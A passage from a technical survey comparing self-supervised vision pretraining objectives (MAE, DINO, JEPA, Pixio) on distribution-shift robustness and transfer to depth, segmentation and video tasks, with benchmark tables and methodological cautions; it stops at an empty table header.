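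How far this applies to photographs depends on whether their views overlap. HaoChen and colleagues argued in 2021 that pictures of two very different bulldogs are linked by a long sequence of possible bulldog pictures, each close to the next. Saunshi and colleagues think the overlap in practice is too small to explain the success of contrastive learning. In their image and text experiments, different architectures and training algorithms gave very different downstream results at similar contrastive losses. Shen and colleagues measured small overlaps with CLIP, which fit this view, but these were overlaps between classes and domains, not within them.

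HaoChen and Ma (2022) responded in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* by adding the architecture to the theory. They show that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores the others. This also removes the earlier bound's requirement that the encoder have more outputs than the graph has clusters. However, the guarantee now depends on the architecture matching the task, which is hard to check for a large vision transformer. For a shifted target, the clusters that the architecture favours must separate the target's classes, and a good result on the source doesn't establish that they do.

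*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) studies when contrastive learning recovers the hidden variables that generated the data, up to a rotation or reflection. If the sampling of training pairs violates the diversity condition, a low loss no longer guarantees recovery, and the experiments show that more data does not fix this. Recovery then depends on structural constraints on the encoder, so two encoders with equally low losses on the same unlabelled images can still transfer differently.

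## Testing objectives under distribution shift

The conditions behind the linear-probe guarantees are hard to check for a large encoder, so engineers usually measure robustness instead of deriving it. They need labelled images that differ from the training data, and a score that separates robustness from ordinary accuracy. The choice of score matters as much as the choice of images, because another score can rank the same encoders differently or as equal.

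### The standard test sets

Most tests begin with an ImageNet classifier, often a linear probe on a frozen encoder, and apply it without retraining to other images of the same categories:

- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs from a repeat of the procedure behind the original test set.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its categories overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions from 200 categories.
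- ImageNet-Sketch has drawings from all 1,000 categories.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs from 200 categories, all of which a ResNet-50 classifier had got wrong.
- ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression to the ordinary test photographs.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) calls a shift natural if the images are unmodified and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Across the 204 ImageNet classifiers tested, robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. DINO's lead over MAE on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence that it would also lead on drawings or on photographs from a new source.

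For the sets with 200 categories, *U-JEPA* (2026) restricts the classifier's predictions to those 200, which makes the task easier than choosing among 1,000. For a fair comparison, the ordinary accuracy should also be computed over those 200 categories, as in Taori and colleagues' tests. The filtering of ImageNet-A can also distort comparisons. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than a ResNet-50, which scores about 76% on ImageNet, were close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rose steeply for better ones. Linear probes on many self-supervised encoders score below 76%, so ImageNet-A may not distinguish between them.

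In WILDS, the collection that includes the Camelyon17 tumour slides, each dataset has its own training set and its own shift. In FMoW, for example, the classifier names the type of building or land use in a satellite image, and the usual score is its accuracy on the geographical region where it does worst.

### Accuracy drop and effective robustness

The accuracy drop is the accuracy on ordinary test images minus the accuracy on shifted ones. It can be a misleading way to compare models that differ in ordinary accuracy. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second model ranks higher by shifted accuracy but lower by the drop. Neither ranking accounts for the tendency of models with higher ordinary accuracy to have higher shifted accuracy too.

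Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with a trend. They took 78 classifiers trained on ImageNet without any special attempt at robustness, converted each accuracy $a$ to $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, and fitted a straight line that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNet-V2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and very good for ObjectNet (0.95). If $\beta$ is the function that this line defines, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

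$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

where ID stands for in-distribution, meaning ordinary test data.

Suppose the trend predicts 65% accuracy on the shifted images for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and 80% for a model with 90%. A model that drops from 80% to 67% then has an effective robustness of +2 points, and one that drops from 90% to 79% has −1. The second model is less robust by this measure, even though its accuracy falls by 11 points and the first model's falls by 13.

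A model can also have high effective robustness when its accuracy is low on both standard and shifted data. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool them, were on average 6.7 points above the trend on a test of neighbouring video frames. But on the hardest frames they were 8.5 points less accurate than the same ResNet-50 architecture without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues call the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes its relative robustness, and say a useful intervention should raise both effective and relative robustness.

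Of the interventions tested, only training on more varied data raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did not do so reliably. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories of ImageNet was 2.1 points above the trend, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), the number of images does not determine effective robustness, since training on a random subset lowers a model's accuracy but moves it along the same trend. Objectives are therefore hard to compare when the encoders were pretrained on different images, because the images alone can cause a difference in effective robustness.

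The term "effective robustness" is also used for other quantities. Siméoni and colleagues report it for object detection on COCO-O, which tests detectors under six kinds of shift. Their figures equal the shifted score minus 45% of the ordinary score, so they use a fixed fraction instead of a fitted trend. Shi, Torr and their co-workers, whose experiments come next, use the term for the plain accuracy drop. They describe this as Taori and colleagues' definition with the sign reversed, but that definition includes a fitted trend and theirs does not.

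### Separating the encoder from its linear head

To find out whether an accuracy drop comes from the encoder or from the probe, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, train two heads on the same frozen encoder $f$. The head $c_i$ learns from in-distribution data, as usual, and the head $c_o$ learns from a small held-out part of the OOD data. The linear-head bias is the OOD accuracy that retraining the head gains:

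$$b = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f, c_o) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f, c_i)$$

The shift sensitivity is the loss that remains:

$$s = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f, c_i) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f, c_o)$$

Adding them gives the accuracy drop, $b + s = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f,c_i) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f,c_i)$.

Shi and colleagues compared eight algorithms on six datasets. The algorithms were three joint-embedding methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL), supervised learning, a plain autoencoder, and three variational autoencoders, which encode an image as a probability distribution instead of a single point. They trained every encoder from scratch on each dataset's in-distribution images, using the same augmentations for all methods and running a hyperparameter search for each one.

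The table gives the family averages in per cent on four of the datasets. The "usual head" column is the retrained-head accuracy minus the head bias, which is the accuracy someone without OOD labels would get. All FMoW figures are for the worst region.

| Dataset | Training | Retrained head | Head bias $b$ | Usual head | Shift sensitivity $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | Joint embedding | 86.1 | 34.8 | 51.3 | 13.7 |
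| | Autoencoders | 79.9 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 20.0 |
| | Supervised | 51.5 | 0.8 | 50.7 | 47.6 |
| CdSprites | Joint embedding | 82.7 | 49.3 | 33.4 | 17.3 |
| | Autoencoders | 52.5 | 19.1 | 33.4 | 47.5 |
| | Supervised | 44.0 | 10.7 | 33.3 | 56.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Joint embedding | 89.8 | 8.8 | 81.0 | 1.6 |
| | Autoencoders | 86.9 | 31.7 | 55.2 | −0.2 |
| | Supervised | 86.8 | 7.4 | 79.4 | 3.5 |
| FMoW | Joint embedding | 29.6 | 7.3 | 22.3 | 9.1 |
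| | Autoencoders | 22.8 | 7.3 | 15.5 | 5.0 |
| | Supervised | 35.6 | 6.9 | 28.7 | 37.7 |

An MNIST-CIFAR image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the training data, every 0 comes with a car and every 1 with a plane, so the digit alone gives the answer. In the OOD data, the pairing is random and the classifier has to identify the photograph. With a head fitted to the training data, encoders from all three kinds of training are about 50% accurate on the OOD data, no better than guessing. Retraining the head on labelled data with random pairing shows that the unsupervised encoders had kept information about the photograph and the supervised encoder had mostly discarded it. The choice of objective therefore makes a difference to OOD accuracy here only when such labelled data is available.

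CdSprites, a set of coloured shapes, gives the same result. Each of three shapes always has its own colour in training, and with the usual head every family classifies shape at chance, or one in three. Accuracy also varies widely within the joint-embedding family. With a retrained head, BYOL reached 91.1% and SimSiam 69.2%, although neither uses negatives. When the training data linked colour and shape less strictly, supervised learning did about as well as joint embedding.

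The evidence from real images is more mixed. On Camelyon17 with a retrained head, joint embedding is only 3 points ahead of supervised learning, and results for a single method varied by 1 to 4 points between runs. SimCLR (92.7%) was clearly ahead of supervised learning, but SimSiam (86.7%) was not. The autoencoders appear to match supervised learning until the head bias is removed. With the usual head they reach 55.2%, barely above chance, even though they have the lowest shift sensitivity of the three families. The retrained head was also trained on many labels, 10% of the OOD test set or about 8,500 patches from the new hospital.

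On FMoW, supervised learning performs best with either head. It also has by far the worst shift sensitivity, because its in-distribution accuracy on the worst region is 73.3%, compared with 27.8% for the autoencoders, so it can drop much more. Shi and colleagues argue that low sensitivity is valuable because in-distribution accuracy then predicts accuracy after deployment. That is a fair point when there is no OOD data to test on, but of these encoders, the supervised one is the best choice for satellite images of a new region.

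Shi and colleagues also created versions of both real datasets in which the hospital or region is correlated with the label during training. When the correlation was perfect, supervised learning lost its lead on FMoW, scoring 25.7% against 26.9% for joint embedding. On Camelyon17 it fell to 73.4%, behind joint embedding at 80.9% and the autoencoders at 83.1%. These results support the claim that supervised encoders degrade more when the training data contain a strong shortcut, but not that unsupervised encoders are more robust in general.

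*MC-PanDA++* (2026) also found an advantage for self-supervision in a controlled comparison. It tested panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects, under a change of domain. With the same backbone, DINO pretraining on ImageNet gave a panoptic quality 4.2 points higher than supervised pretraining on the same images, and 2.5 points higher than supervised pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k.

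None of this is evidence about MAE. Shi and colleagues' autoencoders receive whole, unmasked images, so they may well learn different features.

### Recent comparisons on ImageNet variants

Yamada and Tsai come closest to a matched comparison of DINO-type and JEPA-type encoders. All their encoders are base-size vision transformers pretrained on the same ImageNet images, and their clean linear-probe accuracies differ by at most 3.5 points. Training length, augmentations and optimisation still differ, and each encoder comes from a single pretraining run. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The corrupted column averages accuracy over noise, blur, JPEG compression, contrast and brightness at severity 3 out of 5. The next column gives accuracy when a plain square covers half of the image, and the last gives accuracy when the encoder receives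 only a random quarter of the patches.

| Encoder | Clean | Corrupted | Half covered | Quarter of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 71.2 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 44.3 |
| iBOT | 73.7 | 64.2 | 37.6 | 55.5 |
| LeJEPA | 70.5 | 57.1 | 22.0 | 51.8 |
| I-JEPA | 71.0 | 43.9 | 47.3 | 62.2 |
| DSeq-JEPA | 74.0 | 54.5 | 54.4 | 64.1 |
| Simple I-JEPA | 72.2 | 49.4 | 46.2 | 66.4 |
| PhiJEPA | 71.9 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 64.8 |

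DINO and I-JEPA have about the same accuracy before the shift, so their accuracy drops can be compared without fitting a trend. Corruption lowers accuracy by 13 points for DINO and 27 for I-JEPA, while covering half of the image lowers it by 44 points for DINO and 24 for I-JEPA. Each model does better than the other on the kind of damage that resembles its own pretraining, altered pixels for DINO and hidden blocks for I-JEPA.

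I-JEPA probably does poorly on corrupted images because it trains without colour and blur augmentation, not because it predicts latent targets. PhiJEPA also predicts latent targets and has the same architecture, masks and training schedule as Simple I-JEPA, but it distorts its inputs and has an extra predictor. Its accuracy on corrupted images is 11.5 points higher. After 50 epochs, the distortions alone had cut a measure of how much the features change under corruption from 0.343 to 0.081, and the extra predictor lowered it only to 0.077. Four of the five test corruptions closely resemble PhiJEPA's training distortions, so the test partly measures whether an encoder was trained on similar corruptions.

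Some of these gaps depend on the probe. With an attentive probe, I-JEPA no longer beats DINO on half-covered images (54.4% against 55.5%). It still does worse on corrupted images (51.4% against 68.5%), though with this probe DINO is also 4.8 points more accurate on clean images.

On video, latent prediction looks much better. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2.1, a video relative of I-JEPA, kept the largest share of its accuracy on five of six corruption types, with the largest margins on changes of pixel statistics such as impulse noise, snow and brightness. The other encoders, such as Google's VideoPrism, had different training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. V-JEPA 2.1's representations changed more under corruption than VideoPrism's, as measured by cosine similarity, but its accuracy held up better, so feature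 stability is not a reliable test of robust classification.

Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, fine-tuned MAE on ImageNet, then blurred the test images or hid the patches the model attended to most. Accuracy stayed fairly stable over a wide range of severities, which they attribute partly to the cosine similarity between clean and damaged representations. Fine-tuned MAE may therefore be robust to such damage, but they tested no other self-supervised objective, so the results don't show whether it is more robust than a fine-tuned DINO.

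A direct comparison that includes MAE is badly matched. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Perceive "Where"*, pretrained MAE, MoCo v3 and DINO on ImageNet and applied their linear probes to the variants. MAE was last everywhere, but it used a base-size transformer and the others a small one, and its ordinary accuracy was very low:

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
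|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 44.6 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| MoCo v3 | 61.1 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| DINO | 72.8 | 15.7 | 14.6 |

MAE's poor results on drawings may simply reflect its probe's low ordinary accuracy of 44.6%. By contrast, MoCo v3 trails DINO by 11.7 points on ImageNet but by only 1 point on sketches. Shen, Cai and colleagues mainly tested an extra pretraining task, in which the network predicts the relative position and size of two crops. With this task, MoCo v3 reached 66.1% on ImageNet and 15.9% on sketches, which put it ahead of DINO on sketches but still well behind on ImageNet. The runs with and without the task are properly matched, and they show that adding to an objective can change sketch accuracy by more than the choice between MoCo v3 and DINO does.

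*Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) introduced CAPI, a masked model that predicts clusters of latent patches, and compared it with MAE, I-JEPA and DINOv2 using attentive probes. CAPI beat all its reconstruction-type baselines, among which the paper counts I-JEPA, by more than 19 points on ObjectNet. On ordinary ImageNet, it reduced the gap to DINOv2 from 8.4 points to 3.6, which implies a lead of about 5 points over the best baseline. The larger lead on ObjectNet suggests a gain beyond ordinary accuracy. But the I-JEPA baseline is a larger transformer than the MAE one, and CAPI also comes in versions with more varied pretraining data, so the objective may explain only part of the gain.

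The effects of model size and training data on accuracy under distribution shift are easy to underestimate. Siméoni and colleagues distilled their largest DINOv3 model into a family of smaller ones. From the small to the large member, accuracy rises from 87.0% to 90.2% on ImageNet with corrected labels (ImageNet-ReaL) and from 60.4% to 88.1% on ImageNet-R. *Franca* (2025) reports a similar but smaller effect for Web-SSL, a family of encoders trained on two billion web images. Moving from a large to a giant transformer raised accuracy by 2.3 points on ordinary images and 6.1 points on sketches. A 6-point gap on sketches between encoders trained with different objectives is therefore weak evidence about the objectives if one encoder is larger.

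Comparing encoders of one size doesn't solve the problem, because of the data. These are Siméoni and colleagues' results for large transformers:

| Encoder | ImageNet-ReaL | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 89.7 | 79.1 | 64.7 |
| DINOv3 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 |
| PEcore | 90.1 | 87.7 | 74.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 75.0 |

PEcore and SigLIP 2 learned from images paired with text and DINOv3 learned from images alone, but all three score nearly the same. DINOv2, whose objective is by far the closest to DINOv3's, scores about 10 points lower on both shifted sets. It learned from 142 million images and DINOv3 from 1.689 billion, and DINOv3 also had a much larger teacher and an additional loss term. The larger dataset probably explains much of the gap, but this comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other two changes. The models are also only loosely matched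 on ordinary accuracy, because scores near 90% on ImageNet-ReaL leave little room for a better model to show its advantage.

Results also vary among methods within one family, which is another reason for caution. Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023), in *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, tested six joint-embedding methods on ImageNet-C, all with a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Mean corruption error, which scales the error against that of a reference network, ranged from 70.5 for SwAV to 76.0 for SimCLR. SwAV beat BYOL (73.8) despite a higher error on clean images (29.5% against 28.2%). The number of pretraining passes ranged from 100 to 800, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

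### Steps for a fair test

No published comparison of MAE-type, DINO-type and JEPA-type encoders on the ImageNet variants matches all three of data, architecture and in-distribution accuracy. Someone with a particular target in mind can run a better-matched comparison on a small scale. The order of the steps matters because mistakes in some of them can't be fixed later.

1. Decide whether labels from the shifted data will be available after deployment. If not, the score that counts is the accuracy of the usual head on the shifted data. A high score with a retrained head is then only a diagnosis.

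2. Match the encoders before looking at any results. To compare objectives, use the same pretraining images, architecture and size, and give each objective a similar tuning effort. Record the augmentations too, because they can produce a large difference in robustness by themselves. For ready-made models this is usually impossible, and the conclusion then has to be about the models and not their objectives.

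3. Check whether the pretraining images already include the shifted kind, as DINOv3's probably include drawings.

4. Set aside the shifted test images and don't use them to choose learning rates, layers or checkpoints. Shi and colleagues, following the WILDS protocol, tuned on a separate OOD validation set. If none is available, tune on in-distribution data.

5. Train the same head on the same tokens for every encoder, and repeat with an attentive probe if any of them is a masked model. Measure ordinary and shifted accuracy on the same list of categories.

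6. Compare ordinary accuracies. If they are nearly equal, the shifted accuracies can be compared directly. If they aren't, fit a trend over a set of baseline models and report effective robustness next to the raw scores. Models trained on random subsets of the same data are a cheap way to fill in the trend, since subsampling should move them along it. Whether this also works when only the probe's training data shrinks is less certain.

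7. Train a second head on separate labelled OOD examples, using about as many as the project will really have, and compute the head bias and the shift sensitivity. A large head bias means that new labels are worth collecting for this encoder. If the retrained head is still poor, a different encoder or fine-tuning is more promising.

8. Repeat the pretraining with different random seeds if the budget allows, and otherwise at least the probes. On Camelyon17, where repeated runs of one method differ by several points, a lead of 2 points from a single run is no reason to prefer an objective.

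## Testing objectives on new tasks

A classifier trained on photographs and tested on sketches still has to recognize the same objects, but a new task may depend on different information, such as the distance to a wall or how the camera turned between two frames. An encoder that recognizes objects well may have discarded that information during pretraining, so a high ImageNet score is weak evidence that it will do well on another kind of task.

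### Seven objectives on the same videos

Englert and Dubbelman tested this while keeping much more of the training setup constant than most comparisons. They pretrained a base-size vision transformer from scratch with seven objectives, each for 80,000 updates on K700, a large collection of videos of human actions. Four objectives used single frames: DINOv2, I-JEPA, MAE and a diffusion objective, which trains the network to recover a clean image from a copy with added noise. The other three were video versions of JEPA, MAE and diffusion, trained on clips of eight frames. They ran the same encoder on each frame and passed its output to another transformer, the temporal neck, which combines information across frames. Englert and Dubbelman then froze the pretrained parts and trained a light head for each task.

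Scores in the table are percentages, except for depth, which is the error in metres on indoor scenes. Segmentation is scored by mIoU on ADE20K, a set of varied scenes. The action test, SSV2, uses short clips in which movement matters a great deal. The rotation score is the percentage of cases in which the head recovers the camera's rotation between frames to within a strict tolerance.

| Objective | ImageNet | Segmentation | Depth error | Actions | Camera rotation | Point tracking |
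|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 62.2 | 25.0 | 0.97 | 49.5 | 45.2 | 66.0 |
| I-JEPA | 48.3 | 14.3 | 1.11 | 48.4 | 39.0 | 66.4 |
| Image MAE | 42.7 | 10.2 | 1.20 | 47.8 | 86.2 | 70.3 |
| Image diffusion | 25.0 | 3.7 | 1.26 | 36.7 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
| Video JEPA | 39.8 | 6.8 | 1.23 | 45.4 | 83.8 | 64.9 |
| Video MAE | 23.6 | 4.4 | 1.21 | 51.3 | 90.7 | 71.4 |
| Video diffusion | 17.4 | 2.8 | 1.26 | 39.3 | 88.6 | 69.7 |

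DINOv2 came first and I-JEPA second on all six image tests, which also included two more segmentation datasets and outdoor depth estimation. On the video tests, DINOv2 came first only at recognising K700's own action categories. Video MAE, which does poorly on ImageNet, came first on the other four and beat DINOv2 by 45.5 points on camera rotation.

The gap between the encoders seems to come mostly from the pixel target rather than the video data. Image MAE received only one frame at a time and still scored 86.2% on rotation. Video MAE scored 90.7% with its pretrained temporal neck but 84.4% with the encoder alone, slightly below image MAE. Training on clips seems to add a further gain through the neck.

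One plausible reason is that the pixels of a patch depend on exactly where each edge falls, so a network that restores them has to encode position. DINOv2 matches crops from different places in an image, which may train the encoder to ignore small displacements. Crop matching can't be the whole explanation, because I-JEPA doesn't use it and did even worse on rotation.

The depth result suggests that "geometry" should not be treated as one kind of task. DINOv2 had the lowest depth error of the seven but the second-lowest rotation score. Judging depth from a single image probably depends a lot on recognising what is in it, since a chair or a person has a typical size, while measuring a camera's rotation depends on where points are.

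Englert and Dubbelman also trained the encoder on two objectives at once. Adding image MAE to DINOv2 slightly improved five of the six image scores. ImageNet accuracy rose from 62.2% to 62.8%, the three segmentation scores rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points and the indoor depth error fell from 0.97 to 0.95 metres. The depth error on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, rose from 5.91 to 5.97 metres. If the extra loss had no effect and the six scores moved independently, at least five would still improve by luck about 11% of the time. The scores all come from one encoder, so they aren't independent, and this is weak evidence of a real gain. Adding the diffusion loss, which is also a pixel loss, instead of MAE lowered segmentation on PASCAL VOC from 54.7 to 48.9.

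Combining DINOv2 with video MAE had a larger effect. The joint model beat DINOv2 on eight of nine tests and scored 81.6% on rotation, but its rotation score fell to 53.3% without the pretrained neck. The image encoder alone would therefore provide little of the gain in geometry.

### The effect of a short schedule

Englert and Dubbelman matched the number of updates but not FLOPs or training time. MAE's encoder processes a quarter of the patches of one crop, while DINOv2 processes several crops and also runs a teacher. The runs took between 144 and 224 GPU-hours. If MAE's run was the shortest and DINOv2's the longest, MAE could have made about 125,000 updates instead of 80,000 in the time DINOv2 took. That is still a quarter of the 499,000 in MAE's original ImageNet recipe, so the short schedule probably matters more than the unequal computation.

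DINOv2 also got only 13% of its usual 635,000 updates. But stopping early doesn't hurt all the objectives equally. MAE's ImageNet accuracy is still rising after 1,600 passes over the data. I-JEPA usually needs far fewer updates than MAE, and here it got 43% of its original schedule. Masked models also tend to gain more from larger encoders, and the encoder here was base-size.

All the encoders were weak in absolute terms. DINOv2's depth error of 0.97 metres is about three times that of the largest DINOv3 on the same dataset, though the protocols differ. Englert and Dubbelman limit their claims to this budget, which seems right. On this evidence, DINOv2 is a sensible choice for someone with about 200 GPU-hours and a recognition task, but the table is a much weaker guide for someone with a hundred times as much compute.

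Karthik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs Between Contrastive and Supervised Learning*, pretrained two ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet for 200 passes with identical augmentations, one with a contrastive loss and one with labels. On seven other datasets, the supervised network had higher linear-probe accuracy for roughly the first 10 to 15 passes. The contrastive network then overtook it and stayed ahead, finishing at 50.0% against 29.1% on a dataset of aircraft models. More pretraining did not always raise transfer accuracy, especially for the supervised network. Karthik and colleagues recommend reporting transfer accuracy at points throughout pretraining, so that people with limited compute can find the result for the amount of pretraining they can do.

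### Pixio, a pixel objective at full scale

The best evidence on what a pixel loss can do with a large budget is Pixio, from December 2025. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, started from MAE and made four changes:

- The decoder has 32 blocks instead of 8, so that less of the reconstruction falls to the encoder's last layers.
- The program hides blocks of 4 × 4 patches instead of single patches, though still 75% of the image. With single patches, the network can often fill a gap by copying from its neighbours.
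- The encoder has eight class tokens instead of one, so that they can describe different properties of the whole image, such as its style and layout.
- The training data are 2 billion web images instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million.

The web images needed filtering because product photographs and pages of text dominate the raw collection. Yang and colleagues computed each image's reconstruction loss with an earlier version of the model and kept the image if its loss was at least as high as a random number between 0 and 1. They therefore discarded images that were easy to restore more often. They also removed images with little variety of colour, which are often documents.

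Plain MAE and a modified version were trained on the same filtered images to separate the effect of the changes in method from that of the change in data. The modified version raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet from 37.9% to 59.5% and the ADE20K segmentation score from 37.2 to 46.8, and it cut the NYUv2 depth error from 0.392 to 0.321 metres. MAE's poor results in many comparisons may therefore be due partly to its original recipe rather than to pixel targets in general.

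Yang and colleagues then kept the modified method and changed the data, giving each model about 5 billion images in total, counting repeats:

| Pretraining data | ImageNet, nearest neighbour | NYUv2 depth error | ADE20K segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.3 million) | 77.2 | 0.395 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 75.2 | 0.360 | 44.8 |
| Web images, unfiltered (2 billion) | 54.2 | 0.351 | 44.7 |
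| Web images, filtered (2 billion) | 59.5 | 0.321 | 46.8 |

The dataset that gave the highest ImageNet accuracy was the worst for depth and segmentation. The size of the hidden blocks involves a similar trade-off. Blocks of 2 × 2 patches gave better depth results and blocks of 4 × 4 gave better segmentation, and mixing sizes within one run did not combine the advantages.

The largest Pixio encoder has 5.4 billion parameters. For the main comparisons, Yang and colleagues distilled it into an encoder with 631 million parameters by training the small encoder to reproduce the large one's output vectors. They compared it with a DINOv3 encoder with 841 million parameters, distilled from the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The table gives depth errors in metres for frozen encoders with two kinds of head. The DPT head is the larger network and uses features from four layers at different depths in the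 encoder.

| Encoder | NYUv2, linear | NYUv2, DPT | KITTI, linear | KITTI, DPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.595 | 0.465 | 4.419 | 2.740 |
| DINOv2 (1.1 billion parameters) | 0.560 | 0.355 | 4.425 | 2.424 |
| DINOv3 | 0.559 | 0.320 | 4.944 | 2.386 |
| Pixio | 0.366 | 0.268 | 3.494 | 2.210 |

On indoor scenes, Pixio's depth error is about a third lower than DINOv3's with a linear head but 16% lower with the DPT head, so DINOv3 contains much of the depth information in a form that a linear head can't extract from its output. The choice of head can even reverse a ranking, as on KITTI, where the original MAE beats DINOv3 with a linear head but clearly loses to it with the DPT head.

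Pixio also did well in 3D reconstruction from two photographs, with a camera-pose score of 80.5 on ScanNet++, a set of indoor scans, compared with 68.5 for DINOv3. This fits the strong rotation scores of pixel models in Englert and Dubbelman's experiment. In simulated robot control, Pixio averaged 78.4 over four benchmarks, compared with 77.2 for R3M, a specialised robotics encoder, and 75.3 for DINOv3. Pixio and DINOv3 were nearly tied on segmentation. On ADE20K, Pixio led by 1.3 points with the DPT head and trailed by 0.1 with a linear one.

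DINOv3 is better than Pixio at ImageNet classification with a linear probe, although the gap narrows a lot after fine-tuning the last encoder block. Part of its advantage may come from its data, since ImageNet photographs are repeated until they make up about 10% of its training images. Pixio also had higher relative error than DINOv3 on KITTI and Sintel when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder on synthetic depth data and applied it to unfamiliar scenes. On KITTI, the error was 0.083 for Pixio, 0.081 for DINOv3 and 0.074 for the largest DINOv2. They attribute the KITTI result to the more than one million street images in DINOv2's training data. On Sintel, an animated film, the error was 0.535 for Pixio and 0.393 for DINOv3.

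It is hard to say how much of Pixio's lead in depth estimation comes from its objective. When Yang and colleagues used the modified method to train an encoder of the same size directly, its error on NYUv2 with the DPT head was 0.321, nearly the same as DINOv3's 0.320. The error fell to 0.268 with a much larger teacher, four times as many training images (counting repeats), and some changes in settings. DINOv3's encoder had a large teacher too, so the final comparison isn't unfair, but the two models were trained on different images. Pixio's results therefore show that a pixel objective can match or beat DINOv3 on many depth and 3D tasks, but not that DINOv3's objective would do worse on Pixio's data.

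### Other comparisons on equal data

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, did use equal data at a similar scale, but for a different set of tasks. They trained the Web-SSL encoders with DINOv2's objective and with MAE's on the same 2 billion web images. They then connected each frozen encoder to a language model and tested the combination on 16 benchmarks of questions about pictures. MAE was better than DINOv2 on questions about text and charts at every size from 1 to 5 billion parameters, and worse on the other kinds of question. Reading a letter depends on fine strokes, and a pixel loss directly favors keeping them.

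Fan and colleagues used MAE's standard recipe, which Pixio's results suggest is poorly suited to web-scale data. Pixio's filter, however, removes many images that contain text. Fan and colleagues found that training on a higher share of such images greatly improves performance on text and chart questions, so Pixio may have lost some of MAE's advantage on those questions.

The ranking also changed with model size. Fan and colleagues trained CLIP models on the same collection and its captions. CLIP's scores levelled off above 3 billion parameters, while those of the DINOv2-type models kept rising. From 5 billion parameters, the DINOv2-type models could beat CLIP on average.

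Pixel targets are not always better for geometry. *MaskedVGGT* (2026) pretrains a network on several views of a scene with parts hidden. In small models trained for 60,000 updates and then fine-tuned for 60,000 more, the camera-pose score was 58.1 with pixel targets and 70.0 when the targets were features from a slowly updated copy of the network. Depth was also slightly better with feature targets. The short schedule may again have put pixel targets at a disadvantage.

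### Comparisons of released models

Training every candidate from scratch takes a lot of compute, so most large benchmarks use downloaded pretrained models. The results are useful to anyone choosing a model to download, but they don't separate the effect of the objective from the effects of data, model size and architecture.

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared publicly available encoders on classification, detection, segmentation, image retrieval and shifted data, in more than 1,500 training runs. Two supervised networks, ConvNeXt-Base and SwinV2-Base, performed best overall, followed by a CLIP vision transformer. MAE did comparatively badly. But the MAE encoder was pretrained on only the 1.3 million images of ordinary ImageNet, while the supervised winners used the larger ImageNet-21K and the CLIP model used about 2 billion captioned images from the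 web. Among models with similar amounts of pretraining data, self-supervised and image-text methods did better on classification and retrieval, while supervised methods still did better on detection and segmentation.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that scores on different tasks were strongly correlated, typically above 0.8, and took this as support for general-purpose encoders. The mix of models probably explains most of this correlation, because more data and a better architecture raise scores on nearly every task. The correlation therefore may not contradict the idea that what works best depends on the task. The retrieval results support this explanation. The correlation for retrieval was only 0.49, and it rose to 0.8 after they removed MAE and a network pretrained to estimate depth, two of the models whose training differed most from the others'.

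An earlier benchmark, *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020), kept the architecture and pretraining data constant, and its model rankings varied much more between tasks. It used 40 tasks to test 14 downloaded ResNet-50 encoders, 13 self-supervised and one supervised, all pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows five of the encoders. The second column averages linear-probe accuracy over 11 classification datasets. The detection column gives average precision on PASCAL VOC with most of the encoder frozen, and the surface column gives the mean error, in degrees, in estimating which way each surface faces.

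| Encoder | ImageNet | 11 datasets | Detection | Surface error | ADE20K segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
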